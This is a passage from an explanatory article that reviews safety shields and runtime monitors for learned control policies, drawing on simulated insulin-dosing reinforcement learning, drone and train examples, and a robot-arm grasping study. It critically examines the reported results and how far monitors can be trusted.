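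$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\right],$$

and the index is the average of $r$ over time, so lower is better. The risk is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and roughly 7.7 at both ends of the target range. It reaches about 22.5 at 50 mg/dL and again at 250. A fall of 20 below the range therefore counts about as much as a rise of 70 above it, because low glucose is the more immediate danger.

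Because the Risk Index is a daily average, it can stay low even when a patient has a short emergency. The momentary risk at 40 mg/dL is about 36, so a full hour at that level adds only about 1.5 to the day's index.

### The results without shields

Kwon and colleagues consider a Time-in-Range above 80% and a Risk Index below 5 satisfactory. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none met either target on unseen patients.

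| Algorithm | Time-in-Range, training patients | Time-in-Range, unseen patients | Change (points) | Risk Index, training patients | Risk Index, unseen patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
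| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) includes an approximation of the cost constraint in each policy update. Its Time-in-Range fell from 87.28% (standard deviation 2.22 across three training runs) to 76.73% (3.98), so a patient would spend about 5.6 hours a day outside the range instead of about three. The Risk Index rose from 4.09 (0.65) to 5.72 (1.02).

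PPO-Lag instead subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts that penalty during training, increasing it when cost exceeds the limit. The outcome was much the same. Time-in-Range fell from 85.29% (4.06) to 75.20% (2.63), so patients spent about six hours a day out of range instead of three and a half, and the Risk Index rose from 4.07 (0.95) to 6.23 (0.58).

PCPO is the exception because it never learned the task. It kept the training patients in range only 36.7% of the time, so its small gain on unseen patients isn't evidence of robustness. Kwon and colleagues also describe this as a training failure. They tuned only the learning rates, so a wider search might have produced a better PCPO policy.

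The other seven rows don't show which algorithm handles new patients best. Each algorithm had only three training runs, and RCPO's standard deviation on the training patients was 6.1 points, larger than the 4.3-point gap between the largest and smallest losses in the table.

The policies were trained to keep accumulated cost within a limit of 100, but Kwon and colleagues compared them by different quantities, Time-in-Range and the Risk Index. These clinical measures make the results easier to judge medically, but the table doesn't show whether, or by how much, each policy exceeded its cost limit on the new patients. It shows missed clinical targets instead.

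The appendix also reports how often the unseen patients' glucose was too low or too high. Low glucose was more frequent than high glucose for all seven working algorithms in all three diabetes settings. With type 1 patients, for example, the rates of low and high glucose were 12.4% and 0.3% for CPO, 13.3% and 2.0% for PPO-Lag, and 11.3% and 5.4% for CUP. This happened even though the cost function used in training strongly discouraged low glucose. Just outside the target range, it penalized each mg/dL below 70 by 7.5 times as much as each mg/dL above 180.

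If the policies tend to err in the same direction, they may also recommend similar wrong doses. But the ratio of low to high glucose readings ranged from about two to one for CUP to more than thirty to one for CPO. There is also no matching breakdown for the training patients, so the tendency toward low readings may partly predate the shift.

### How much of the loss comes from the new patients

The training episodes lasted one day and the evaluation episodes seven, but this doesn't seem to explain the loss in performance on unseen patients. In an appendix that checks the reward against clinical outcomes, Kwon and colleagues mention that they report performance on the training patients over seven days too. If they had used one-day runs for the training patients, some of the loss might have come from errors that build up over a week.

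The size of the loss is less certain, because the paper gives more than one set of results for the unseen patients. The appendix tables list CPO's unshielded Time-in-Range as 81.73% for type 1 diabetes, 82.33% for type 2 with a pump and 75.81% for type 2 without one. These average 80.0%, compared with 76.7% in the main table. For PPO-Lag, the appendix average is 78.8%, compared with 75.2% in the main table. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy. With the appendix figures, the loss shrinks to 7.3 points for CPO and 6.5 for PPO-Lag. All seven working algorithms still do worse on the unseen patients, by between 5.2 and 11.5 points.

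A more serious difficulty is that the two groups contain different people. Patient 1 in an age group might simply be easier to control than patients 2 to 10. Some of the loss would then appear with any policy, even one trained on the new patient from the start. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have trained a policy on each of the other patients and used its score as a reference. Suppose the transferred policy kept patient 5 in range 76% of the time. If a policy trained on patient 5 managed 88%, the 12-point difference would be due to the transfer, but if it also managed 76%, the transfer would have caused no loss.

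The study included no such reference policies. However, one of its shields raised CPO's Time-in-Range on unseen type 2 patients with a pump to about 95%. This is indirect evidence that much of the loss was avoidable, since at least in that setting, the new patients were not inherently hard to keep in range.

### Why similar averages do not show shared errors

Seven algorithms with different update rules all got worse, and by roughly similar amounts. These averages don't show whether the algorithms fail in the same situations, which would make them useless as checks on one another. On the unseen patients, CPO was out of range 23.3% of the time and PPO-Lag 24.8%. PPO-Lag could have been out of range every time CPO was, or the two might never have been out of range together. CPO's losses might even come mainly from patients 3 and 4, and PPO-Lag's from patients 8 and 9.

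There is good reason to suspect that the policies' errors overlap somewhat. Within each age group and diabetes setting, the policies learned from the same single patient, with the same 14 inputs, the same reward and cost, and policy networks of the same size. Of the design choices that could make their errors differ, only the algorithm varied. These similarities don't show how much the errors overlap.

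Matching the two glucose records by time of day wouldn't show how the policies' doses differ for a patient in the same condition, which is the difference a runtime check would use. Once the policies recommend different doses, their patients' conditions diverge. At 3 p.m., CPO's patient might have a glucose level of 110 mg/dL and a lot of active insulin, while PPO-Lag's patient has 190 mg/dL and none. The delay in insulin's effect is another problem, because a low reading at 4 p.m. may result from a dose at 2 p.m.

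A usable record would contain each state that one policy reaches, the dose it gives there, and the dose the second policy would have given. Researchers could then restart the simulator from each state twice, once with each dose, keeping the meals, random noise and later actions the same. The lowest and highest glucose over the next few hours would show which dose was harmful.

Here are four invented entries from such a record. A dose counts as harmful if glucose later falls below 70 mg/dL, and the check raises an alarm if the doses differ by more than one unit.

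| State | Acting policy's dose | Second policy's dose | Lowest glucose after acting dose | Lowest glucose after second dose | Result of the comparison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1.0 units | 1.2 units | 95 | 92 | no alarm, correctly |
| 2 | 3.0 units | 0.5 units | 58 | 88 | harmful dose caught |
| 3 | 3.0 units | 2.8 units | 58 | 60 | **harmful dose missed** |
| 4 | 1.0 units | 3.0 units | 95 | 58 | false alarm |

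Each policy recommends a harmful dose in two of the four states, so their average rates of harm are identical. The comparison detects one of the acting policy's two harmful doses and misses the other, a missed-failure rate of 50%. If the second policy had been wrong in states 1 and 4, with safe and clearly smaller doses in states 2 and 3, the comparison would have detected both. If it had recommended about three units in both states 2 and 3, the comparison would have detected neither. The average rate of harm is the same in all of these cases.

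The record has to include the doses as well as whether each was harmful, because two harmful doses can still differ enough to raise an alarm. In that case, the fallback would have to be something other than the second policy's dose.

Kwon and colleagues don't report a comparison of this kind, but their simulator is well suited to one because a real patient can't be given two different doses from the same starting point. The simulator could also test whether changing the checker's algorithm or its training patient exposes more of a policy's harmful doses. For a CPO policy trained on patient 1, one candidate checker would be a PPO-Lag policy trained on the same patient, and another would be a CPO policy trained on patient 2. Both would be run on the states that the first policy reaches with patients 3 to 10.

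## Fixed limits and a learned forecast as checks on insulin doses

A designer can check each dose against a fixed limit or a forecast instead of comparing one policy with another. A fixed limit blocks an excessive dose however confident the policy is. A forecast might also catch a dose that looks ordinary but will do harm an hour later. Kwon and colleagues tested both checks on the same policies and the same unseen patients.

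### Limits on actions, rates and states

The simplest fixed limit caps each dose. A pump set to block any bolus above five units would block a recommendation of 12 units, regardless of why the policy chose it. But it would still deliver any wrong dose of up to five units, including the two units in the earlier example that suited the training patient but endangered a patient twice as sensitive to insulin.

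A rate limit restricts how fast an action may change or how often it may recur. The diabetes simulator, for instance, requires an hour between boluses. This prevents a burst of doses but not a gradual build-up, which clinicians call *insulin stacking*. Suppose a patient takes two units at noon, 1 p.m., 2 p.m. and 3 p.m., and each dose wears off evenly over four hours. Every dose obeys both limits, but just after the last one, 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5 units are still active. If each unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, the patient's glucose will fall another 150 mg/dL unless they eat.

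A limit on a measured or estimated state can catch the build-up. *Insulin-on-board* is an estimate of the insulin still active from earlier doses. A rule that blocks new doses while this estimate exceeds two units would have stopped the 2 p.m. dose, because 2.5 units were still active. But someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and the right value depends on the patient. The virtual patients in the diabetes study weigh between 24 and 111 kg, so an amount of insulin that barely affects the heaviest adult could be dangerous for the lightest child.

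### Logical shields

A *logical shield* derives the allowed actions from a model of how the system moves from one state to another, so engineers don't have to pick a limit for every situation. They mark the unsafe states in the model, such as collisions, and an algorithm works backwards from them. It labels a state "dangerous" if, whatever the agent does there, the environment could push it into an unsafe state. It then adds any state from which the environment could force the agent into a dangerous one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent out of the unsafe and dangerous states, however the environment behaves.

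Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a drone on a grid, where wind from the southwest can blow it diagonally. In a cell beside a building, flying either north or east could end in a crash, so that cell is dangerous. Cells two or three moves away can be dangerous too. "Fly north" is a normal command that any action limit would allow, but the shield blocks it wherever it could make a crash unavoidable, regardless of how the policy rates the command.

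Absolute safety is often impossible. A drone, for example, can't rule out every collision with an erratic neighbour. A probabilistic shield therefore allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at most $\varepsilon$, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. That assumption can make the shield far too permissive. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an action that carries a 10% risk each time it is taken, when the permitted risk is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action at every step because the agent could always behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it all four times reaches an unsafe state with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

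*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) deals with this by dividing the permitted risk among the steps. Each of the four steps would get 2.5%, so the shield would reject the risky action every time, even though taking it once would be acceptable.

The shield's risk calculation depends on its model. In one of the simulations by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. If a displacement in a certain cell means hitting a building, and the permitted risk is 5%, the shield lets the drone fly there. If a storm then raises the true probability to 30%, the shield still calculates 5% and lets the drone fly there. The shield also can't correct a vision system that fails to recognise the building.

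Goodall and Belardinelli's method can guarantee safety from the start of training only if the transition probabilities are known exactly. If engineers have to estimate them from data, the guarantee weakens to a statistical one. In the deep-learning version, it holds only if the learned model is correctly calibrated.

### Control barrier functions and run-time assurance

For systems that move continuously, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

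$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. If the policy's command breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the nearest command that meets it.

For example, suppose a drone is flying towards a wall $d$ metres away, with $h = d$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ per second. In still air, $d$ shrinks at the commanded speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le 0.5d$. The drone may fly at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. Enforcing this limit keeps the drone from ever reaching the wall, even if the policy misclassifies the wall as open sky and always outputs full speed.

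With a steady tailwind of 1 m/s that the model doesn't include, the distance shrinks at $0.5d + 1$. Starting from 4 m, the drone hits the wall after about 2.2 seconds, although every command satisfied the condition. Engineers can add a margin for wind, but they have to decide beforehand how much wind to allow for.

*Run-time assurance* keeps a second, simpler controller in reserve. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Goodall and Belardinelli name as a forerunner of shielding. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge while the simple one could still recover from the current state, and switches to the simple one just before it no longer could.

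A train travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that slow it by 4 m/s² needs $20^2/(2 \times 4) = 50$ metres to stop. A monitor that hands control to a trusted emergency-braking controller 50 metres before an obstacle will prevent the collision, no matter why the learned driver was heading for it. This distance assumes dry rails. If wet rails halve the deceleration, the train needs 100 metres and hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, even though the trusted controller works as designed. If the learned driver confidently takes the wrong branch line at a safe speed, the monitor never intervenes. The trusted controller must also be a safe alternative in the current conditions, unlike the shutdown that followed the failed range check on Ariane 5 flight 501.

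### The rule-based insulin shield

Kwon and colleagues modelled their rule-based shield on safety features of commercial insulin pumps. At each five-minute step, the shield checks the glucose level, its recent change and the insulin on board, then applies the first rule that matches.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Glucose below 70 mg/dL | 15 g of rescue carbohydrate, no insulin |
| Glucose above 250, with less than 2 units on board | A bolus, with its size left to the policy |
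| Glucose below 100 and falling | No insulin |
| Anything else | The policy's own action |

With the shield, low glucose became rarer in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes setting reported in the appendix. But in those same 23, high glucose became more common and the Risk Index got worse. Time-in-Range fell in 18 of the 24.

PPO-Lag on type 1 patients is a typical case. The rate of low glucose fell from 13.3% to 3.5%, but the rate of high glucose rose from 2.0% to 14.2%. Time-in-Range dropped from 78.7% to 73.2%, and the Risk Index rose from 5.5 to 9.4.

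Kwon and colleagues blame a feedback loop. If glucose is 260 with one unit of insulin on board, for example, the shield forces a bolus, and the policy, which was trained on a different patient, chooses its size. If the dose is too large for this patient, glucose falls below 100. The shield then blocks further insulin, but the excessive dose is already in the body. If glucose falls below 70, the patient has to eat, and the carbohydrate pushes it up again, perhaps past 250, which restarts the cycle. Each rule is reasonable for the current reading, but none accounts for the effects still to come from earlier doses and meals.

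The simulator may have amplified the swings. According to the appendix, a patient whose reading is below 70 eats every requested meal, even if the last meal was less than an hour earlier. The shield requests 15 g at every step, and food takes time to raise the reading. Twenty minutes below 70 could therefore lead to four rescue meals, or 60 g of carbohydrate.

### The predictive shield, step by step

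The predictive shield is meant to account for delayed effects by forecasting them. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) also pairs an insulin-dosing policy with a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that learns how fast a system's state changes and adds up those changes over time. Kwon and colleagues' forecaster belongs to the same family of models.

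Their policy chooses from a fixed list of bolus sizes and meal sizes and gives each option a probability. The shield adjusts these probabilities at every step:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours rescue carbohydrate and penalises all insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecast.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the policy's most probable bolus sizes, pairs each with every meal size, and forecasts the glucose curve for each pair.
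4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat under 180.
5. Separately, whenever glucose is between 70 and 180, it penalises every bolus above the two lowest levels on the list.

If no forecast crosses a threshold, the forecasting step changes nothing. If the shield lacks enough history to make a forecast, it relies on the fixed rules.

The predictive shield therefore relies partly on fixed rules. The study compares it with the rule-based shield and with no shield, but not with the bolus cap and rescue rule alone, so we can't tell how much of the predictive shield's benefit comes from forecasting.

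Kwon and colleagues introduced the pause between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small amounts of noise near the boundary made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending rescue carbohydrate. However, this range is where a patient is closest to danger. The simulator blocks insulin below 70 mg/dL, but a patient at 78 mg/dL and falling can still get a small dose without a forecast check.

The penalties are also finite, and this matters for confident errors in particular. The shield adds a negative number $\beta$ to the logarithm of a risky action's probability and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If the policy gave the risky action a probability of $p$ and the shield penalises nothing else, the new probability is

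$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{p\,e^{\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Kwon and colleagues chose $\beta$ from −5, −10 and −15 for each algorithm. The table shows the probability that remains for a dose the shield flags.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Policy was 90% sure of the dose | Policy was 99.9% sure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −5 | 5.7% | 87% |
| −10 | 0.04% | 4.3% |
| −15 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

With the weakest penalty, a sufficiently confident policy overrides the check. The forecast would have detected the error, but the patient would probably have received the dose anyway. A hard block, like the pump's five-unit limit, can't be overridden by a confident policy.

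The same formula explains why the predictive shield can do little for a very poor policy. If the shield flags every option it examines, it subtracts the same amount from each, so the policy still ranks them the same way. The rule-based shield can impose its own action instead. Kwon and colleagues report that it could therefore outperform the predictive shield when the underlying policy was bad, and name CUP and PCPO as examples. Their appendix only weakly supports this. By Time-in-Range, the rule-based shield beats the predictive one in only one of 24 cases, PCPO on type 2 patients without a pump, by 47.3% to 45.4%. For CUP, the predictive shield is better in all three diabetes settings.

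### A theorem about forecast errors

The shield demands a forecast of at least 80 although the clinical limit is 70. The extra 10 mg/dL is a margin for forecast error, and Kwon and colleagues prove what it guarantees. Write $\hat{G}_\tau(a)$ for the forecast glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and $G_\tau(a)$ for the true value. The theorem assumes that over the whole forecast period,

$$\Pr\left(\max_\tau\left[\hat{G}_\tau(a) - G_\tau(a)\right] \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

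In words, the forecast is almost never more than $\varepsilon$ too high, and $\alpha$ is the small probability that it is. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr\left(\min_\tau G_\tau(a) \ge 70\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for every permitted action. The proof is short. If the forecast never goes below $70 + \varepsilon$ and is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high, the true value can't go below 70. Only overestimates matter here, since a forecast that is too low makes the shield more cautious about low glucose.

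Suppose the lowest forecast value after a dose is 84, so the dose passes because the forecast stays above 80. If the forecast is 8 too high, the true minimum is 76, and the margin is large enough to cover the error. If it is 25 too high, the true minimum is 59, and the shield has allowed a harmful dose without any sign of trouble. The rescue rule might then act, but it can't remove the insulin. It might also act late, because the simulated sensor can read up to 10% high, so a true value of 59 could read as about 65.

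Whether an error of 25 is plausible depends on which of the paper's error figures applies. On five held-out days of simulated data, the forecaster's average error was 2.8 mg/dL and its root-mean-square error was 4.4. The researchers set the margin at roughly twice the root-mean-square error. But the average errors are much larger in another appendix table, which reports them by age group and diabetes setting for what they call the unseen test set.

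| Average forecast error (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error exceeds the margin. These averages count errors in both directions, so they don't give $\alpha$ directly, but an overestimate of 25 would not be unusual for a child with type 1 diabetes. Since the paper has no measured value of $\alpha$, the theorem can't be used to determine how safe the shielded doses were. In their conference slides, Kwon and colleagues make the more cautious claim that better calibrated forecasts give a stronger check.

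The shield could miss a large share of failures even when $\alpha$ is small. For example, 20 of 1,000 proposed doses might be harmful, and the forecaster might overestimate by more than the margin on 10 of the 1,000, making $\alpha$ 1%. If all 10 of those doses are harmful, the shield misses half of the failures. This could easily happen if the policy and the forecaster both do badly on the same unusual patients.

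The guarantee also covers only permitted actions that the shield has examined, and only until the forecast period ends. It doesn't cover the band between 60 and 80 or a flagged dose that gets through because the penalty was too weak.

### What the shield gained

The predictive shield still worked much better than the fixed rules by most measures. The next table shows the change in Time-in-Range on unseen patients, in percentage points, compared with no shield.

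| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO-Lag | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| **Average of the eight** | **+4.5** | **+7.8** | **+4.4** |

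For PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump, the 14.15-point gain is almost three and a half extra hours a day in the target range. With the shield, 14 of the 24 combinations met both clinical targets, a Time-in-Range above 80% and a Risk Index below 5. Subtracting the reported improvements suggests that only two combinations, both using CPO, would have met them without the shield.

The paper's summary figures slightly overstate the gains. The abstract reports gains of 13–14% for PPO-Lag and CPO, but these figures hold only for type 2 patients with a pump. The text also gives the average gain for type 1 as 6.08 points, whereas the eight rows average about 4.5. Leaving out CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that gained nothing in type 1, gives an average of 6.06, which may explain the reported figure.

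Some individual gains are also uncertain. CRPO's gain of 11.80 points has a standard deviation of exactly zero, which is hard to believe for three separate training runs. In a later test, Kwon and colleagues varied how often patients followed advice and reported the shield's gains averaged over all three settings. With perfect compliance, the gains were 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lag, but averaging their rows in the table gives 7.8 and 8.9. They had also picked the penalty that gave the best Time-in-Range in that test, which should have made the gains larger. The shield still produced gains of 3.6 and 5.0 points when patients accepted only half of the recommendations.

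In 21 of the 24 combinations, the rule-based shield left patients with less low glucose than the predictive shield did. This was its only advantage, and averages of this kind also hide it. For CPO in type 1, the rate was 12.4% without a shield, 5.5% with the predictive one and 1.8% with the fixed rules. For TRPO-Lag in type 2 without a pump, the rates were 20.8%, 14.0% and 4.8%. A designer who cared mainly about preventing low glucose would have reason to keep a fixed suspension rule alongside the forecast, though the study doesn't test using both.

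The predictive shield also made glucose more variable for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes without a pump. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly. They consider the swings medically justified because Time-in-Range and the Risk Index also improved.

For the seven policies that had learned the task, the predictive shield intervened on 28–34% of decisions. It also increased PPO-Lag's computing time for the evaluation about 41-fold, from 10.5 to 434 seconds, while the rule-based shield needed 32 seconds. The added time matters less for an insulin adviser that acts every five minutes than it would for a drone.

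The paper reports how often the shield intervened and how the patients fared, but it does not report a missed-failure rate, which would require counting the harmful doses the shield let through.

### Which patients the forecaster had seen

The policies and the forecaster are both learned models, but they weren't trained on the same patients. The shield's success therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster trained on the same patients as a policy would catch that policy's errors under distribution shift or share its blind spots.

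Each policy trained only on patient 1 of its age group. For the forecaster, Kwon and colleagues used a CPO policy to generate 15 days of simulated glucose records "for each cohort", but they don't state which patients the records came from. They describe splitting the training and evaluation data by day, so the forecaster may well have trained on patients 2 to 10 too. If it did, that could explain why its average error was only 2.8 mg/dL in one test and up to 30 mg/dL in another.

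The appendix is much clearer about what happens afterwards. The forecaster contains several learned response patterns $g_1, \dots, g_K$, and its prediction for a patient is the weighted sum

$$\hat{y} = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_K g_K.$$

For each test patient, the researchers choose the weights that best fit stretches of that patient's own records, including the glucose changes that followed. So although the policies received no further training on the new patients, the forecaster was adjusted to each of them before it was used to check doses.

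Adjusting to individuals reduced the forecaster's average error by only 1–10%, depending on the group. This comparison doesn't show how much test-patient data helped, because both versions used it. The version without individual adjustment applied one set of weights to everyone with the same diabetes setting, and the researchers calculated those weights by averaging over the test patients. The policies never had this information.

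This is a strength in practice. A pump that has recorded a patient's glucose for a few days has information about their insulin sensitivity, and a designer should use it. But we can't conclude that the check would have worked without that information, or that it would work on a patient's first day.

A direct test of the shared blind spot would be to retrain the forecaster on patient 1 alone, with no adjustment, and record which harmful doses it approves for patients 2 to 10. In the earlier example of the two-unit dose, a forecaster that had learned only from the training patient would predict a glucose of 110 and approve the dose, but the new patient's glucose would fall to 50.

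## Five copies of a robot policy that agreed on the wrong action

The forecaster that checked insulin doses was a different kind of model from the policy. A simpler second learner is another copy of the policy. In an *ensemble*, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points and use *ensemble disagreement*, the spread among the copies' outputs, as a sign of uncertainty. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no examples of failure and no model of the task. Ahmed and Begum (2026) tested it on a robot arm in *TAIL-Safe* and found it barely better than guessing.

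The policies were trained by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations and never receives a reward. Unlike a reinforcement learner, an imitator trained on successful demonstrations has no examples of its own mistakes in its training data. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning, although the check works the same way for both.

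### The candy-picking test

The robot had to grasp one particular candy from a cluttered table. Ahmed and Begum guided the arm by hand through 45 demonstrations and trained a *flow-matching* policy on them. Such a policy starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form an action like the demonstrated ones. When the researchers moved the objects by up to 5 cm and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, the policy succeeded in only 20% of 200 simulated runs. In the other runs, it approached at the wrong angle, stopped short, closed the gripper in the wrong place or picked the wrong candy.

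The ensemble consisted of five copies of the policy, which were trained with different random starting weights and differently shuffled data. At each step, each copy output an action, and the variance of the five actions was the alarm score. On 480 recorded episodes containing 59,779 state-action pairs, this score had an AUROC of 0.525 for both single steps and whole episodes, where 0.5 is chance.

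Ahmed and Begum explain that the copies tended to output the same wrong action. Suppose the red candy is 2 cm to the right of the gripper and a yellow one is 3 cm to the left. If all five copies move left, their variance is as low as when all five correctly move right.

An AUROC near 0.5 means the alarm does about as well as guessing, but it doesn't prove this explanation, because harmless disagreement would also lower the AUROC. If the robot can grasp a candy equally well from either side, the copies may split between the two and produce a high variance in a safe state. The paper doesn't report the variances, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

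Some of the recorded failures may also have had causes other than the policy. To collect enough failures, the researchers moved objects, injected random noise and deliberately pushed some runs towards the edge of the safe region. The ensemble's variance depends only on the actions the copies propose, not the one the robot carries out. If a push caused a failure, the ensemble would be counted as missing it even if all five copies had agreed on the right action. The paper doesn't break down the 0.525 by cause.

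Ahmed and Begum describe the failures as in-distribution, which is clearly true for the monitors they trained on the perturbed runs. But the policy learned from 45 demonstrations, and they had moved the objects away from the demonstrated positions, so the policy arguably faced a mild shift. The experiment doesn't test what an ensemble does in a drastically different scene.

### Second learners trained on failures

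The other monitors had a large advantage over the ensemble because they learned from examples of failure. One was a learned version of the control barrier function described earlier, a single network that Ahmed and Begum trained to classify each state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Its AUROC was 0.987. Their own monitor, a safety value function, reached 0.999.

The value function builds on three scores. Visibility measures how close the target is to the centre of the camera image. Recognizability measures how closely the scene resembles the demonstrations, based on features from the policy's own visual network. Graspability measures how well the gripper lines up with a good grasp. A small network called WeightNet sets the weight of each score at each stage, because the gripper necessarily blocks the camera's view at the end of a successful grasp. The weighted sum, minus a threshold, is a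 heuristic score $h$ between −1 and 1, with positive values counting as safe.

A state can look fine at the moment and still be on the way to failure. The value function $Q(s,a)$ therefore estimates the worst score still to come if the policy keeps going. To train it, the researchers built a realistic simulated copy of the workspace from 100 photographs and ran the policy about 500 times per task, with roughly 40% failures. They gave the end of each run a value of +1 for success or −1 for failure, then worked backwards:

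$$y_t = \min\left(h(s_t,a_t),\; 0.99\,y_{t+1}\right).$$

The network learns to predict $y_t$. In a hypothetical run with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 before a success, the training targets are about 0.29, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30, because the lowest later score carries back to the earlier steps. If the same run ends in failure, the targets are about −0.96, −0.97, −0.98 and −0.99, although every momentary score was positive. The network can thus learn which ordinary-looking states tend to come before a failure, while an ensemble of imitators has no comparable data to learn this from.

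When $Q$ falls below zero, the fallback adjusts the proposed action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest. The barrier function worked poorly for this despite its high AUROC, because its output was almost flat across 97.4% of the unsafe region and gave little indication of which direction was safer. Recovery succeeded in 6.9% of cases with the barrier function and in 100% with $Q$. But the researchers counted a recovery as successful if $Q$ classified the new action as safe, which favors a procedure designed to raise $Q$.

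### Where the labels came from

An AUROC of 0.999 is only as meaningful as the labels behind it. The paper doesn't say directly how the researchers labelled each step in the comparison. The only labelling rule in the main text is

$$y_t = \min_{k \ge t} h(s_k,a_k),$$

which depends entirely on the heuristic score. The version in the appendix, given above, adds the outcome of the run but still uses $h$ at every step.

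The reported counts also suggest that the labels don't just record how each run ended. In a related set of 270 runs, 152 succeeded and 118 failed, and the labels mark 8,133 steps as safe and 18,844 as unsafe. If every step were labeled with its run's outcome, successful runs would have averaged 54 steps and failed runs 160, but the paper gives a typical length of 80 to 120. Many steps in successful runs must therefore be labeled unsafe, which happens under either rule if $h$ drops below zero partway through.

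The evaluation labels therefore probably come from $h$, the same score the monitor uses, which would inflate the monitor's result. The score $h$ alone also has an AUROC of 0.999, as we would expect if the labels came from it. The barrier function was trained directly on these labels, so its AUROC of 0.987 may be inflated too.

The training and test data may also overlap. According to the appendix, WeightNet trained on 270 runs, 152 safe and 118 unsafe. The main text reports almost perfect classification by WeightNet on a set with the same counts, and the Ahmed and Begum project page describes 270 runs as "held-out".

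Circular labels favour the monitors built on $h$, but they don't explain why the ensemble's variance had almost no relation to failure. At worst, they make the ensemble look somewhat weaker than it is, because some of its apparent misses may be dips in $h$ that didn't matter.

The robot trials provide better evidence for the monitor, because whether a grasp succeeds doesn't depend on $h$. On the real arm, the policy alone completed 25% of runs that involved picking up candy and 20% of runs that involved moving an object into a bowl. With the monitor and its fallback, it completed all 50 runs of each task. The candy-picking baseline can't be exact, since 25% of 50 is 12.5 runs. The true failure rate with the monitor could still be up to about 7% after 50 straight successes, and the Ahmed and Begum project page says only that the robot completed every "recoverable" episode.

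It is also unclear how much warning the monitor gives. The main text reports an average of 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, but the appendix reports 23 milliseconds. The robot receives a new command every 50 milliseconds, so a 23-millisecond warning would leave no time for even one correction.

### Beyond five centimetres

According to Ahmed and Begum, the monitor's main limitation is that its value function's predictions become unreliable when an object is more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from its usual position, because the visual features are then unlike any in the training data. They used the same limits when generating the training runs. The monitor also can't adapt to a new kind of disturbance after training.

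Their project page gives a more optimistic account. It describes tests with a blocked camera, large displacements and new objects, and reports that $Q$ fell below zero in every case before the robot completed an unsafe action. It doesn't give the number of trials. The two accounts are compatible if the monitor happened to be right in a few demonstrations, but that wouldn't make its predictions reliable outside the training range.

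The monitor may also fail on the same inputs as the policy, because its recognizability score uses the policy's own visual network. If that network represents an unfamiliar candy in almost the same way as the red one, the policy may reach for the unfamiliar candy and the score will stay high.

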